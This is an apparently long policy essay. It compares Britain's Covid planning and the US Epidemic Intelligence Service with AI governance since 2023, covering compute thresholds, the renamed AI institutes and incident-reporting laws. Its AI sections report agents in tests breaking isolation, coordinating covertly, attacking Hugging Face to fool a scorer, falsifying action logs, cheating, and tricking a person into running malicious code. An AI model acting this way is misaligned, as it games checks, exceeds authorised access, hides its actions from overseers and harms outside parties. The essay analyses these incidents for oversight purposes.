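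The US government founded the Epidemic Intelligence Service, which trains doctors and scientists to investigate outbreaks, in 1951, during the Korean War, because it feared an attack with germs. The service's officers have instead spent most of their time on natural outbreaks and sometimes on faulty vaccines. They handled these dangers well even though they had little to do with war, whereas Britain coped badly with a disease fairly similar to the one it had planned for.

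### Influenza and everything else

When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his officials told him that pandemic influenza was the government's highest risk. They put its likelihood at 3 percent in any given year and its "reasonable worst case" at 750,000 deaths. Only the likelihood came from the three influenza pandemics they counted in the twentieth century, since the death tolls Hallett lists for those are far lower: 228,000 in Britain for 1918, about 5,000 for 1957 and 37,500 for 1968. The briefing therefore combined the likelihood of any influenza pandemic with the death toll of one much worse than any on record.

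The planning figures for other new diseases were far smaller. In the table, "cases" means people who fall ill but survive.

| Risk assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: cases | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

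The small figures came from SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 of the 8,096 people known to have caught it in 2002 and 2003. The government's advisers on dangerous pathogens had called another outbreak of that kind probable, but said they could not estimate anything beyond it. The health department still made SARS its only scenario. By June 2023 Covid had killed more than 225,000 people in Britain, over 1,100 times the 200 deaths in the 2019 assessment. The public version had allowed for up to 100 deaths, which the statistician David Spiegelhalter calls "the underestimate of the century" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from module 1 of the Covid inquiry*.

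In effect, officials had divided new diseases into those too big to stop and those small enough for contact tracers to stop. The 2019 scenario for a new disease assumed that tracing would contain it, while the influenza scenario left out countermeasures. Nobody had planned for a disease that could reach everyone but was still worth trying to contain. Hallett thinks a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, a deadlier coronavirus first identified in 2012.

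Even the plan for small outbreaks may not have existed. Between 2008 and 2019 the risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan but never received it, and found only interim plans that two public health agencies had written for themselves.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergencies unit, told the inquiry that it was unreasonable to plan for everything, and that her unit did not have the staff to work through several pandemic scenarios. Britain used its risk assessment to identify the capabilities it needed, and planned to adapt them quickly to whatever happened. This resembles the argument for general capacity, and several scientists who criticised the planning also want generic capabilities. But Britain had few capabilities to adapt, because the influenza scenario had not required them.

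### A strategy for coping

The health department published its influenza strategy in November 2011. Officials believed that it would also work for other respiratory diseases, which they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The strategy itself named SARS as a disease it could be adapted to.

Britain's influenza plan assumed that half the population would develop symptoms and that 2.5 percent of those people would die if no treatment worked. In Britain's 2020 population of 67 million, that would mean 837,500 deaths. Local planners were to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths within 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three weeks.

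The strategy proposed little to reduce these numbers before a vaccine arrived. It said that stopping a new virus abroad or at the border would almost certainly be impossible, and that nobody should count on local restrictions to delay its spread. Ill people should stay at home and everyone should wash their hands, but the government would encourage healthy people to carry on as normal and would use legal compulsion only as a last resort. The strategy did not mention suppression, which means cutting infections enough to make the epidemic shrink.

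Hallett praises the strategy's advice to ministers to consider society and the economy as well as health, respond in proportion to the danger and stay flexible. But the strategy didn't specify what a proportionate response to a mild or a severe disease would be. Despite its stated flexibility, it also didn't provide the laboratories, contact tracers or isolation facilities that another disease might require.

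British officials expected a terrible pandemic, but the mild influenza pandemic of 2009 probably made them too confident that their system could handle it. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* says the 2011 strategy assumed that the effects of the next pandemic would be mild, but the strategy's own figures don't support that.

Britain's stockpiles of protective equipment carried over to Covid better than the arrangements for distributing them. Masks work against many viruses, and Britain had hardly touched its stores in 2009. Christopher Wormald, the health department's top official, told the inquiry that the country as a whole never ran out during Covid, but that some places ran short and some staff had to use the wrong kind of equipment. Hancock said it had been hard to get equipment out of the stores quickly.

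Research was a cheaper and probably more successful form of preparation. From 2009 to January 2020 the government committed about £3.8 million to nine "hibernated" studies, which scientists design in advance and start when an outbreak begins. Peter Horby, who chaired one of the government's advisory groups during the pandemic, says such studies were among the things that worked well. A draft emergency law for an influenza pandemic was also useful, because officials could adapt it into the Coronavirus Act of March 2020.

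### What the exercises rehearsed

Officials had several chances to notice what was missing. In February 2016 they held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS in England. The simulated outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

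Nobody took responsibility for the actions. The health department partly completed some of them, but it never produced the South Korean paper or the work on quarantine. It had begun a separate study of quarantine in East Asia, then paused it to free staff for other work.

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. More than 950 people spent three days on an imaginary influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. But the organisers set it in the seventh week, when the chance to stop the virus early had passed. They had built the strategy's main assumption into the exercise, so it could not show that the assumption was wrong.

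Cygnus did show that Britain's plans were insufficient for a severe pandemic, even one of influenza. In February 2017 a committee of ministers asked officials to consider encouraging people outside essential services to stay at home, planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and taking more radical measures to control transmission. The new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board that took up the work left out all three and concentrated on deciding which patients to treat, supporting social care, handling the dead and covering for absent staff.

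The ministers' committee never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. According to the BBC, the government had completed only eight of Cygnus's 22 recommendations by June 2020, partly because it had also been preparing to leave the European Union without a deal.

Many people who could have used the findings never saw them. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020. It first heard of Exercise Alice in 2022 through the inquiry. Its chief executive said knowing about the quarantine discussion would have changed local plans.

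None of the exercises in the four nations rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdown. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, told the inquiry that his agency had never planned to do mass testing or tracing. In its plans for dangerous diseases, "large scale" meant a few hundred cases.

### Why ministers abandoned the strategy

The strategy set out how to manage a very large number of deaths. When those deaths became a real prospect, ministers wanted to prevent them, and the strategy was little help. Hancock called it "woefully inadequate". On 23 March 2020 the government ordered people to stay at home, a step that the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse says it had not planned. The government had no guidelines on when to start a lockdown and no clear idea of what one should achieve. Officials also had to build a mass testing and tracing system from nothing.

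In 2017 British ministers discussed keeping people at home, and large-scale restrictions had been discussed in the United States more than ten years earlier. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury from 2010 to 2016, was therefore not quite right when he told the inquiry that nobody had thought a lockdown possible until China imposed one. But no British official had been responsible for working out what a lockdown would cost, so the Treasury had no plan for paying people to stay at home.

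Hallett notes that the strategy was never properly tested, because the government neither followed nor adapted it. So nobody can say how many people would have died under it. The more limited conclusion is that the strategy depended on accepting an outcome that politicians rejected once it was close.

### Was influenza the mistake?

Thomas House, a mathematical statistician at Manchester, thinks the claim that Britain prepared for flu and not Covid "makes little sense". MERS and SARS are both coronaviruses but need different responses, and the plan never treated every influenza pandemic as mild. House adds that American officials considered something like lockdown under George W. Bush and shelved it under Obama. Experts had serious doubts about whether restrictions would reduce transmission, and worried that they would harm people's wellbeing and might make the toll of infection worse in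 the end. House thinks the inquiry should have given more weight to this early uncertainty and not attributed expert consensus to "groupthink", especially where the consensus proved largely correct.

Christophe Fraser, an epidemiologist at Oxford, makes a related but more damaging criticism of the plan. He judges it unfit "as much for flu as for other viruses" because it left out the possibility of holding back the wave of infections while scientists prepared a vaccine. If he is right, Britain would have been in serious trouble even if the pandemic had been influenza.

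Other scientists think the difference between the viruses mattered a lot. Tom Solomon argues that testing healthy people and tracing their contacts was more useful against Covid than it would be against influenza, because people with Covid can infect others for longer before they feel ill, and many never feel ill. Woolhouse says that because Covid spreads more easily than influenza, social distancing had to be far more severe than anyone had planned. But the contrast isn't as sharp as Solomon suggests. Martin Hibberd, a specialist in emerging diseases, points out that many people with pandemic influenza also spread it with few symptoms, and Hallett's table lists symptomless infection as widespread in every influenza pandemic since 1918.

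The severity of Covid can't explain why the influenza plan failed. Hallett gives an estimate that Covid killed between 0.67 and 1.18 percent of the people it infected. At that rate, if it had infected 80 percent of the population with nothing to slow it, about 360,000 to 630,000 people would have died, fewer than in the influenza scenario. The assumed severity was disastrously wrong only in the separate scenario for other new diseases.

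Poor execution certainly made things worse, but it isn't a complete explanation either. If the readiness board had finished everything on its list, Britain would have had better arrangements for triage and mortuaries, but still no system for mass testing. The unfinished work from Exercise Alice was a greater loss, because it concerned a coronavirus and how to contain one. Part of that work, a briefing paper on South Korea, would have cost almost nothing.

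Hancock told the inquiry that the strategy's "flawed doctrine" of coping with a pandemic rather than preventing it was a much bigger error than planning for influenza. He had an obvious reason to blame the 2011 strategy, because he had been responsible for it for 18 months before Covid arrived. But Jeremy Hunt, the previous health secretary, agreed with him, and Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed, adding that a country also needs a plan for when prevention fails.

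The plan's aim is hard to separate completely from its choice of disease. The belief that nobody could stop the spread was most plausible for influenza, and officials then applied it to any pandemic. House is right that a plan with "coronavirus" on the cover would not have helped much by itself. But doubts about lockdown were not a reason to neglect laboratories and contact tracing, which might have made a long lockdown less necessary. Planning for the wrong threat probably did harm indirectly, by making it seem pointless to build what Britain turned out to need.

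South Korea and Taiwan both expanded testing within weeks and quarantined people who might be infected. Hunt told the inquiry that Britain might have avoided its first lockdown if it had learned from them. However, both countries had prepared for another coronavirus after outbreaks of MERS in South Korea and SARS in Taiwan. Because the new threat was also a coronavirus, their success supports preparing for the right threat at least as much as it supports flexible institutions.

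Hallett thinks a testing and tracing system would clearly have been worth building in advance. By one estimate, the government spent more than £376 billion in total because of Covid. If a system ready to expand saved only 5 percent of that, or £18.8 billion, and a pandemic on this scale came once a century, the expected saving would be £188 million a year, not counting any lives saved. The system would therefore be a low-regret measure if it cost up to that much a year, but only if people kept it working through decades without a pandemic.

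### What Britain has changed

The 2022 risk assessment includes more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases. Wormald and other health officials say they now rely less on plans for a named disease and more on capabilities they can combine in different ways. The government published a resilience framework in December 2022 and a new biological security strategy in June 2023. The strategy provides for a "Biothreats Radar" to spot dangers early and a minister who reports to Parliament.

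Hallett welcomed much of this in July 2024 but found it vague. The framework had no new money, some of its target dates ran to 2030, and the biological strategy had no deadlines to judge it by. The government had still not revised its 2011 influenza strategy. She wanted it to keep the core of its Covid testing and tracing system so that officials could restore the full system quickly.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) asked every responsible body to say within six months how it would act on the chair's recommendations. The government replied in January 2025, and that autumn it ran Exercise Pegasus, its first national pandemic exercise on such a scale since Cygnus. It is harder to tell whether Britain has become more adaptable, because officials also called the 2011 strategy flexible. The best evidence would be laboratories and contact tracers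 that the government pays for even in years without an epidemic.

### Langmuir's other use for germ warfare

In 1949 Alexander Langmuir took charge of epidemiology at the federal agency in Atlanta that later became the CDC. The agency had grown out of a wartime campaign against malaria. My Hero, a website of short biographies, quotes Henderson, a former student of Langmuir's, as saying that state officials were reporting every fever as malaria. When Langmuir checked, he found hardly any cases. According to the website, he used the malaria money to set up the Epidemic Intelligence Service, while the usual explanation is that the service was created out of fear of biological warfare. Both could be true, since the end of malaria left the agency needing a new purpose and the Korean War gave Langmuir a strong argument for one.

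Langmuir shared the fear of biological warfare that he exploited. In *Early publications on BW theory*, a memo from around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, he recalls joining a top-secret committee on biological warfare in 1947, whose experts judged germ weapons a distinct threat to the United States. In the summer of 1950, soon after the Korean War began, the surgeon general put him on a group assigned to write a national civil defence manual on biological warfare. He also published two articles asking doctors and the public to take the threat seriously, and forty years later he saw no need to retract anything in them.

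Langmuir saw that a germ attack would at first look like any other outbreak. Somebody would have to notice the unusual cases, work out what the patients had in common and trace the source. So he could train people for an attack by sending them to ordinary outbreaks. Recruits served for two years and learned mostly by investigating outbreaks, often at the request of a state health department. The war made recruitment easier because young doctors could meet their military obligations by joining the service.

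### The Cutter incident and after

The service had its most important early test in April 1955. The government had just licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, and within two weeks doctors were reporting that some vaccinated children had become paralysed. If the vaccine itself was dangerous, the campaign would have to end. But polio was common enough that some children would have caught it anyway.

Within days Langmuir's staff had set up a national system for reporting polio cases. For each patient, they asked when the child had been vaccinated, in which limb, and which company had made the vaccine. The cases clustered among children given Cutter Laboratories' vaccine, and the paralysis often began in the injected limb. Some of Cutter's batches turned out to contain live virus, which paralysed more than 150 people and killed ten. Many of the victims had caught the virus from vaccinated children.

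This evidence allowed the government to blame faulty production rather than the vaccine in general. It withdrew Cutter's product, paused the campaign while it tightened its safety tests, and then resumed it. Similar surveillance helped to end the swine flu programme of 1976, so the method was useful whether the right decision was to continue or to stop. Although this work had nothing to do with war, an officer looking for the source of a germ attack would have asked much the same questions.

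Officers later worked on the influenza pandemic of 1957 and on smallpox eradication abroad. They investigated the American Legion deaths of 1976, and in 1981 one of them helped write the first report of what became known as AIDS. After the anthrax letters of 2001, they helped trace the infections. The letters were a small-scale version of the biological attack feared in 1951, and by then the service had fifty years of practice on other threats.

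### Skill, practice or the founder

Langmuir's intentions mattered, and he had time to carry them out. He kept his post until 1970, according to the Johns Hopkins Medical Archives' *Alexander D. Langmuir by unidentified photographer*. But intentions can't be the whole explanation. The same fear had also led him to want better civil defence against germ weapons, and that effort didn't last as the Epidemic Intelligence Service did. He wrote in his memo that the civil defence programme "atrophied to complete inanition" while most doctors stayed indifferent to the subject.

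The service had work to do every week, whereas a civil defence manual was useful only in an attack. A state with a food poisoning outbreak needed an epidemiologist at once. Such ordinary outbreaks kept the officers' skills fresh and gave health departments a reason to defend the service. They also exposed mistakes quickly, since more people usually fell ill if an officer blamed the wrong food.

Langmuir's officers could practise constantly only because their skill was general. If he had trained them only to recognise anthrax, they would have had almost nothing to practise on. But general skill doesn't seem to last without practice, as the Air Force's neglected Y2K inventories suggest. Constant practice on ordinary outbreaks is the most convincing of the three explanations, though it depended on a general skill and a determined founder arranged it.

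Britain's experience fits this fairly well. Its system for small outbreaks of dangerous diseases got real practice during the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, when officials screened travellers and followed up contacts. Britain had three cases and no onward spread. The pandemic strategy was not used regularly. Officials' only recent experience of a pandemic was the mild influenza of 2009, two years before the strategy appeared, and Cygnus later showed that people relied on their memories of that year more than on the written plans. Frequent practice on varied problems is useful, but one easy success may leave officials less prepared than no experience at all.

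The comparison makes the American service look too successful in some ways. It trains a few dozen people a year, while Britain needed a system that could test and trace millions. The United States had the service in 2020 and still struggled with testing, partly because the CDC's first test kits were faulty. People also remember the service because it survived, unlike most of the civil defence schemes of the early 1950s. The service is good evidence that an institution can keep a small pool of expertise useful as threats change, but it doesn't show how to keep a very large capacity ready.

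The service's usefulness has not made it secure. The Trump administration came close to dismissing many of its officers in February 2025 and again that October, but backed down both times.

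## AI rules and testing bodies since 2023

The Epidemic Intelligence Service had half a century to practise on unexpected threats. Governments' AI institutions are about three years old at most, so any verdict on them is provisional. But AI has changed so fast that some of the assumptions behind them are already out of date, and a serious incident in July 2026 tested several of the institutions at once.

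### A number that stands for danger

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report on their most powerful AI models. Nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone has built and tested it, so officials based the requirement on the amount of computation used in training. They set the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications, and at 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models that worked with biological sequences such as DNA.

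President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but the EU's AI Act of June 2024 contains a similar rule. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

Both thresholds assume that danger grows with training computation. There was good evidence for part of this assumption, since a model's errors fall fairly smoothly as developers add computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Its practical abilities grow less predictably. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of GPT-3. Early versions could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped.

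Computation is also a practical proxy because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can check it afterwards. Since the largest training runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. But regulators have not agreed on what to count. Most estimates cover only the final run of a model's main training, while the EU also counts later fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data, so the same model can have two totals.

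### How the link weakened

According to the same article, better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given capability about every nine months. At that rate, the requirement fell by a factor of 2^(30/9), or about 10, in the thirty months between June 2024 and December 2026. A model that would have needed 10^25 FLOP when the EU adopted its Act would now need about 10^24, and the presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply to it.

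DeepSeek had demonstrated the problem by the end of 2024, when its V3 model competed with the best American models of its day using a third of the training compute set as the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

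Then developers found ways to make a model much more capable after its main training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Such a model does better when it can write more or make more attempts, but the extra computation isn't included in any training threshold. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger model's answers and gains much of its ability without repeating the larger model's training. The table gives OpenAI's and DeepSeek's own results on a difficult American mathematics contest for school students.

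| Change | Added training computation | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trains V3 to reason | About 4 percent of V3's | 15.6% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI picks o1's best answer from 1,000 attempts | None | 74% | 93% |
| DeepSeek has a small model copy its R1 reasoning model, instead of training it to reason directly | Very little | 47.0% | 72.6% |

The small model in the last row learned from about 800,000 examples written by R1. The EU would count the computation used to write them, but this is tiny compared with the amount used to train R1.

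A mathematics contest doesn't measure danger, but Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they had unusually large reasoning budgets, some far larger than OpenAI's customers can buy. A model's abilities now depend partly on how long someone is willing to pay to run it, which nobody knows when training ends.

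Ball had objected to thresholds on more general grounds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 post on the blog Hyperdimensional. Ball argued that computation costs money, so companies already want to use less of it, and a threshold gives them another reason. If regulators raise the threshold to keep up with the largest models, it will cover only a few big companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities below it. If they leave it unchanged, it will eventually cover much of the industry. Ball would have kept thresholds for reporting at most.

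### What a first filter can miss

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these facts. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold only as a filter to select models for closer study, and having some way to update it. On this view, it doesn't matter much if the filter selects harmless models, because tests will clear them.

Suppose developers release 500 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous, and a threshold selects 25 for testing, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Good tests will clear the 17 harmless models with modest effort, but nobody will test the other 475, which include two dangerous models. If cheaper training moves four more dangerous models below the threshold, the regulator will miss six of the ten however good its tests are. Testing can correct for a threshold that selects too many models, but it can't catch dangerous models that were never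 selected, and reasoning, distillation and cheaper training all make such misses more likely.

The EU has a partial remedy. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose that risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines kept the threshold at 10^25 and clarified that a company modifying somebody else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. This rule is another proxy based on computation, and distillation and training in reasoning often need far less than a third.

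California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers models above 10^26 FLOP but places the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to a California Assembly analysis, a developer that meets only the compute threshold has to publish a high-level transparency report. The revenue threshold is a sensible way to identify developers that can afford to comply, but revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is.

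The state's Department of Technology must also review the law's definitions every year from 2027, as Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* explains. But the department can only advise the legislature, which would have to pass another law to change them. A July 2025 draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer directly, but the legislature dropped this more flexible design.

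New York's RAISE Act is much like California's law, but it lets regulators make rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had also tried to close one of the gaps directly, by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing.

These arrangements are better than those in the digital tape law of 1992. Still, officials revised the limit on supercomputer exports many times while keeping a metric that no longer worked, and officials who review the 10^26 threshold each year could make the same mistake.

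### Two institutes change their names

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an international summit on AI safety, and the United States announced one of the same name that week. Both were to test advanced models and develop better testing methods. In late 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Both institutes had dropped the word "safety" from their names by the middle of 2025.

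| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute (AISI), February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), June 2025 |
| Less emphasis on | Bias and freedom of speech | Fairness, "responsible AI" |
| More emphasis on | Crime, including fraud and child abuse | Foreign models, American influence over standards |
| Kept | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; research on control of AI | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; voluntary agreements with companies |
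| Early funding | £100 million | $10 million from Congress for 2024 |

Britain's institute changed less than its new name suggests. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said at the time that its work would not change. It kept its staff, more than 100 of them technical, and a budget of about £66 million a year. It set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, but kept studying whether people could lose control of AI systems. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI do what its developers intend.

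The American change was sharper. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He said CAISI would look for "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess Chinese models and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. The institute's first director had left in February 2025, and its parent agency had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted in research partners.

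Even so, some of the technical work carried over. In January 2025 the earlier institute's staff published improved tests of agent hijacking, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or email and an AI agent obeys them. That September, CAISI used the same expertise for a new political purpose, running tests of this kind on DeepSeek's models. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions.

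### Adaptation or politics

One reading is that both governments adapted sensibly. In 2023 many people worried about a mixture of AI risks: biased decisions, false information, weapons and machines beyond human control. A small institute can't study everything, and later events supported the emphasis on security. Models became much better at finding flaws in software, and the most serious incidents of 2026 were break-ins.

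The timing suggests that the changes may have been political. Britain renamed its institute three days after it and the United States refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and the American change followed a change of president. Neither government published evidence that bias had become a smaller problem. By contrast, when the NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA, it could cite experiments in which mice had not caught a virus.

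The political explanation seems to fit better with what the governments dropped, and the technical one with much of what they kept. Ministers decided that bias would no longer be a priority, but staff kept choosing and designing tests according to what new models could do. That is a fairly good result for general capacity, at least in Britain, but it is less help to someone wrongly refused a loan by a biased system, who now depends on another regulator to investigate.

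The American institute also had less capacity to redirect. By the summer of 2026, its supporters were still asking Congress for a legal mandate and $84 million a year. Because the institute depends on voluntary agreements and the commerce secretary's priorities, the secretary can change its direction quickly.

AISI's testing exposed an assumption that the institute had kept when it changed its name. Its *Incident Report*, published in the summer of 2026, explains that AISI tests models "under deliberately permissive conditions", with internet access and some safety filters turned off. This is a reasonable way to find out what a criminal could do with a model. But in 122 runs of a fictional hacking scenario, agents took 19 actions that nobody had authorised, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them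 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to trick a real person into running it.

The institute had not told the agents what not to do on the internet, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of the technical report. Once staff noticed, they declared an incident, stopped the tests and briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The tests were meant to measure the danger from people who misuse AI, but the testing itself became a source of danger. To its credit, the institute had also been testing models for cheating, and found that every leading model it tested cheated.

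### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI made a similar mistake with far more agents. In July 2026 it was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. It launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of problems called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to be isolated from the others and from the internet. Some problems were impossible, and agents that received one often began looking for a way to cheat.

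About 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. It also found that they had already worked out how to produce answers, though early accounts had assumed they wanted to steal them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

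The damage was limited. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that the agents reached some internal datasets and passwords, and that Hugging Face then cancelled the passwords. But OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible until about a week after the attack. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attacker had taken any of its data. An internal alarm went off on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July, and it told the public on 21 July.

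There had been warnings. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters summarises a talk in which OpenAI staff described finding and removing an earlier message board. A model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. Küsters adds that some agents had written in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules, but OpenAI had no reliable way to find such remarks among millions of records.

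METR's report is the best independent account of the agents' behaviour, but it has clear limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed to study only the period from 26 June to 13 July and not to examine OpenAI's security or its response. OpenAI could remove any information that was not public. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes it. It also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

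### Why California did not require a report

OpenAI was big enough for the new state laws to cover it. The arguments about compute thresholds were irrelevant to this incident because the difficulty was the definition of an incident.

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the three definitions are identical. There are four categories, and three of them apply only after actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if all of the following are true:

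- the model used deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring;
- this happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour;
- it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that the agents had researched how to alter the records of their actions, and that about 7 percent of the records it evaluated contained small falsifications. This makes the first condition easier to satisfy, although the agents were trying to fool a scorer and perhaps not OpenAI's security staff. The second condition is arguably satisfied too, since ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception. The third is the hardest, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to increase the risk.

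On 10 August, 16 days before METR published its findings, an official from the California governor's emergency office told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena object to such a threshold because officials need a report to find out whether an incident involved deception or a risk of catastrophe. Under these laws, nobody has to send a report until somebody has settled both questions.

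A duty to report would not have brought the news much sooner. If the reporting period had started on 20 July, New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July and California's 15-day limit on 4 August, both after OpenAI spoke publicly on 21 July. The report would not have contained much either, since the laws require little more than a date and a short summary. A broader duty might have been more useful in May, when OpenAI first detected irregular activity and nobody outside the company knew.

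Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both of California's bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack if the governor had not vetoed it in 2024. He may be right, but the outside audits that bill also required would have happened once a year, and agents attacked Hugging Face over a few days. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

### The dispute over Europe's law

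The EU had identified the right danger. The European Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber attacks among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. But experts disagree about whether the law covers a model that escapes during a test.

Küsters thinks the Act's duty to report serious incidents probably doesn't cover this one. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty applies to companies whose models are already there. Küsters considers this gap structural because the most demanding tests take place before release. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, reach the opposite conclusion about this incident, but warn that future ones may not be reportable. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models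 involved, has since gone on sale. An incident involving only a model that was never released would presumably be a harder case.

OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office voluntarily. The office could not compel an answer in July because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers the resulting investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had broken into three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

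The law was useful within weeks, despite doubt about its scope. A company that refuses such a request or gives misleading answers can be fined for that alone, whatever the final view on testing. The power to ask questions suited the new situation better than the duty to report, because officials can decide what to ask once they know roughly what happened.

The Act doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a separate security incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

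### Who could have responded

The table compares the main public bodies as they stood in July.

| Body | How it could learn of the attack | Power over OpenAI | Danger it was designed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law enforcement | Hugging Face reported it | Criminal investigation | Human attackers |
| California's emergency office | Company reports, which it did not think the law required | None of its own | Mass harm, or a model that deceives its developer |
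| EU AI Office | OpenAI's voluntary disclosure | None until 2 August | Risks from models on the market |
| AISI | Voluntary agreements with companies | None | Misuse and loss of control |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements with companies | None | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, foreign models |

The body with the strongest powers had been designed for the threat least like this one. An expert quoted by KQED, a public broadcaster, said that if a person had done what the agents did, investigators would have treated it as espionage and probably as a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law mostly covers intentional acts, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) found no clear answer on who would be liable under existing American law.

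General legal powers were still useful afterwards, because prosecutors and legislators could start asking questions without a statute about AI agents. California's attorney general announced an investigation, Mission Local reported, even though state officials had decided that SB 53 did not require a report. The US Senate began its own inquiry in September, according to *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026). But prosecutors and legislators were slow, and members of Congress who demanded records from OpenAI got little.

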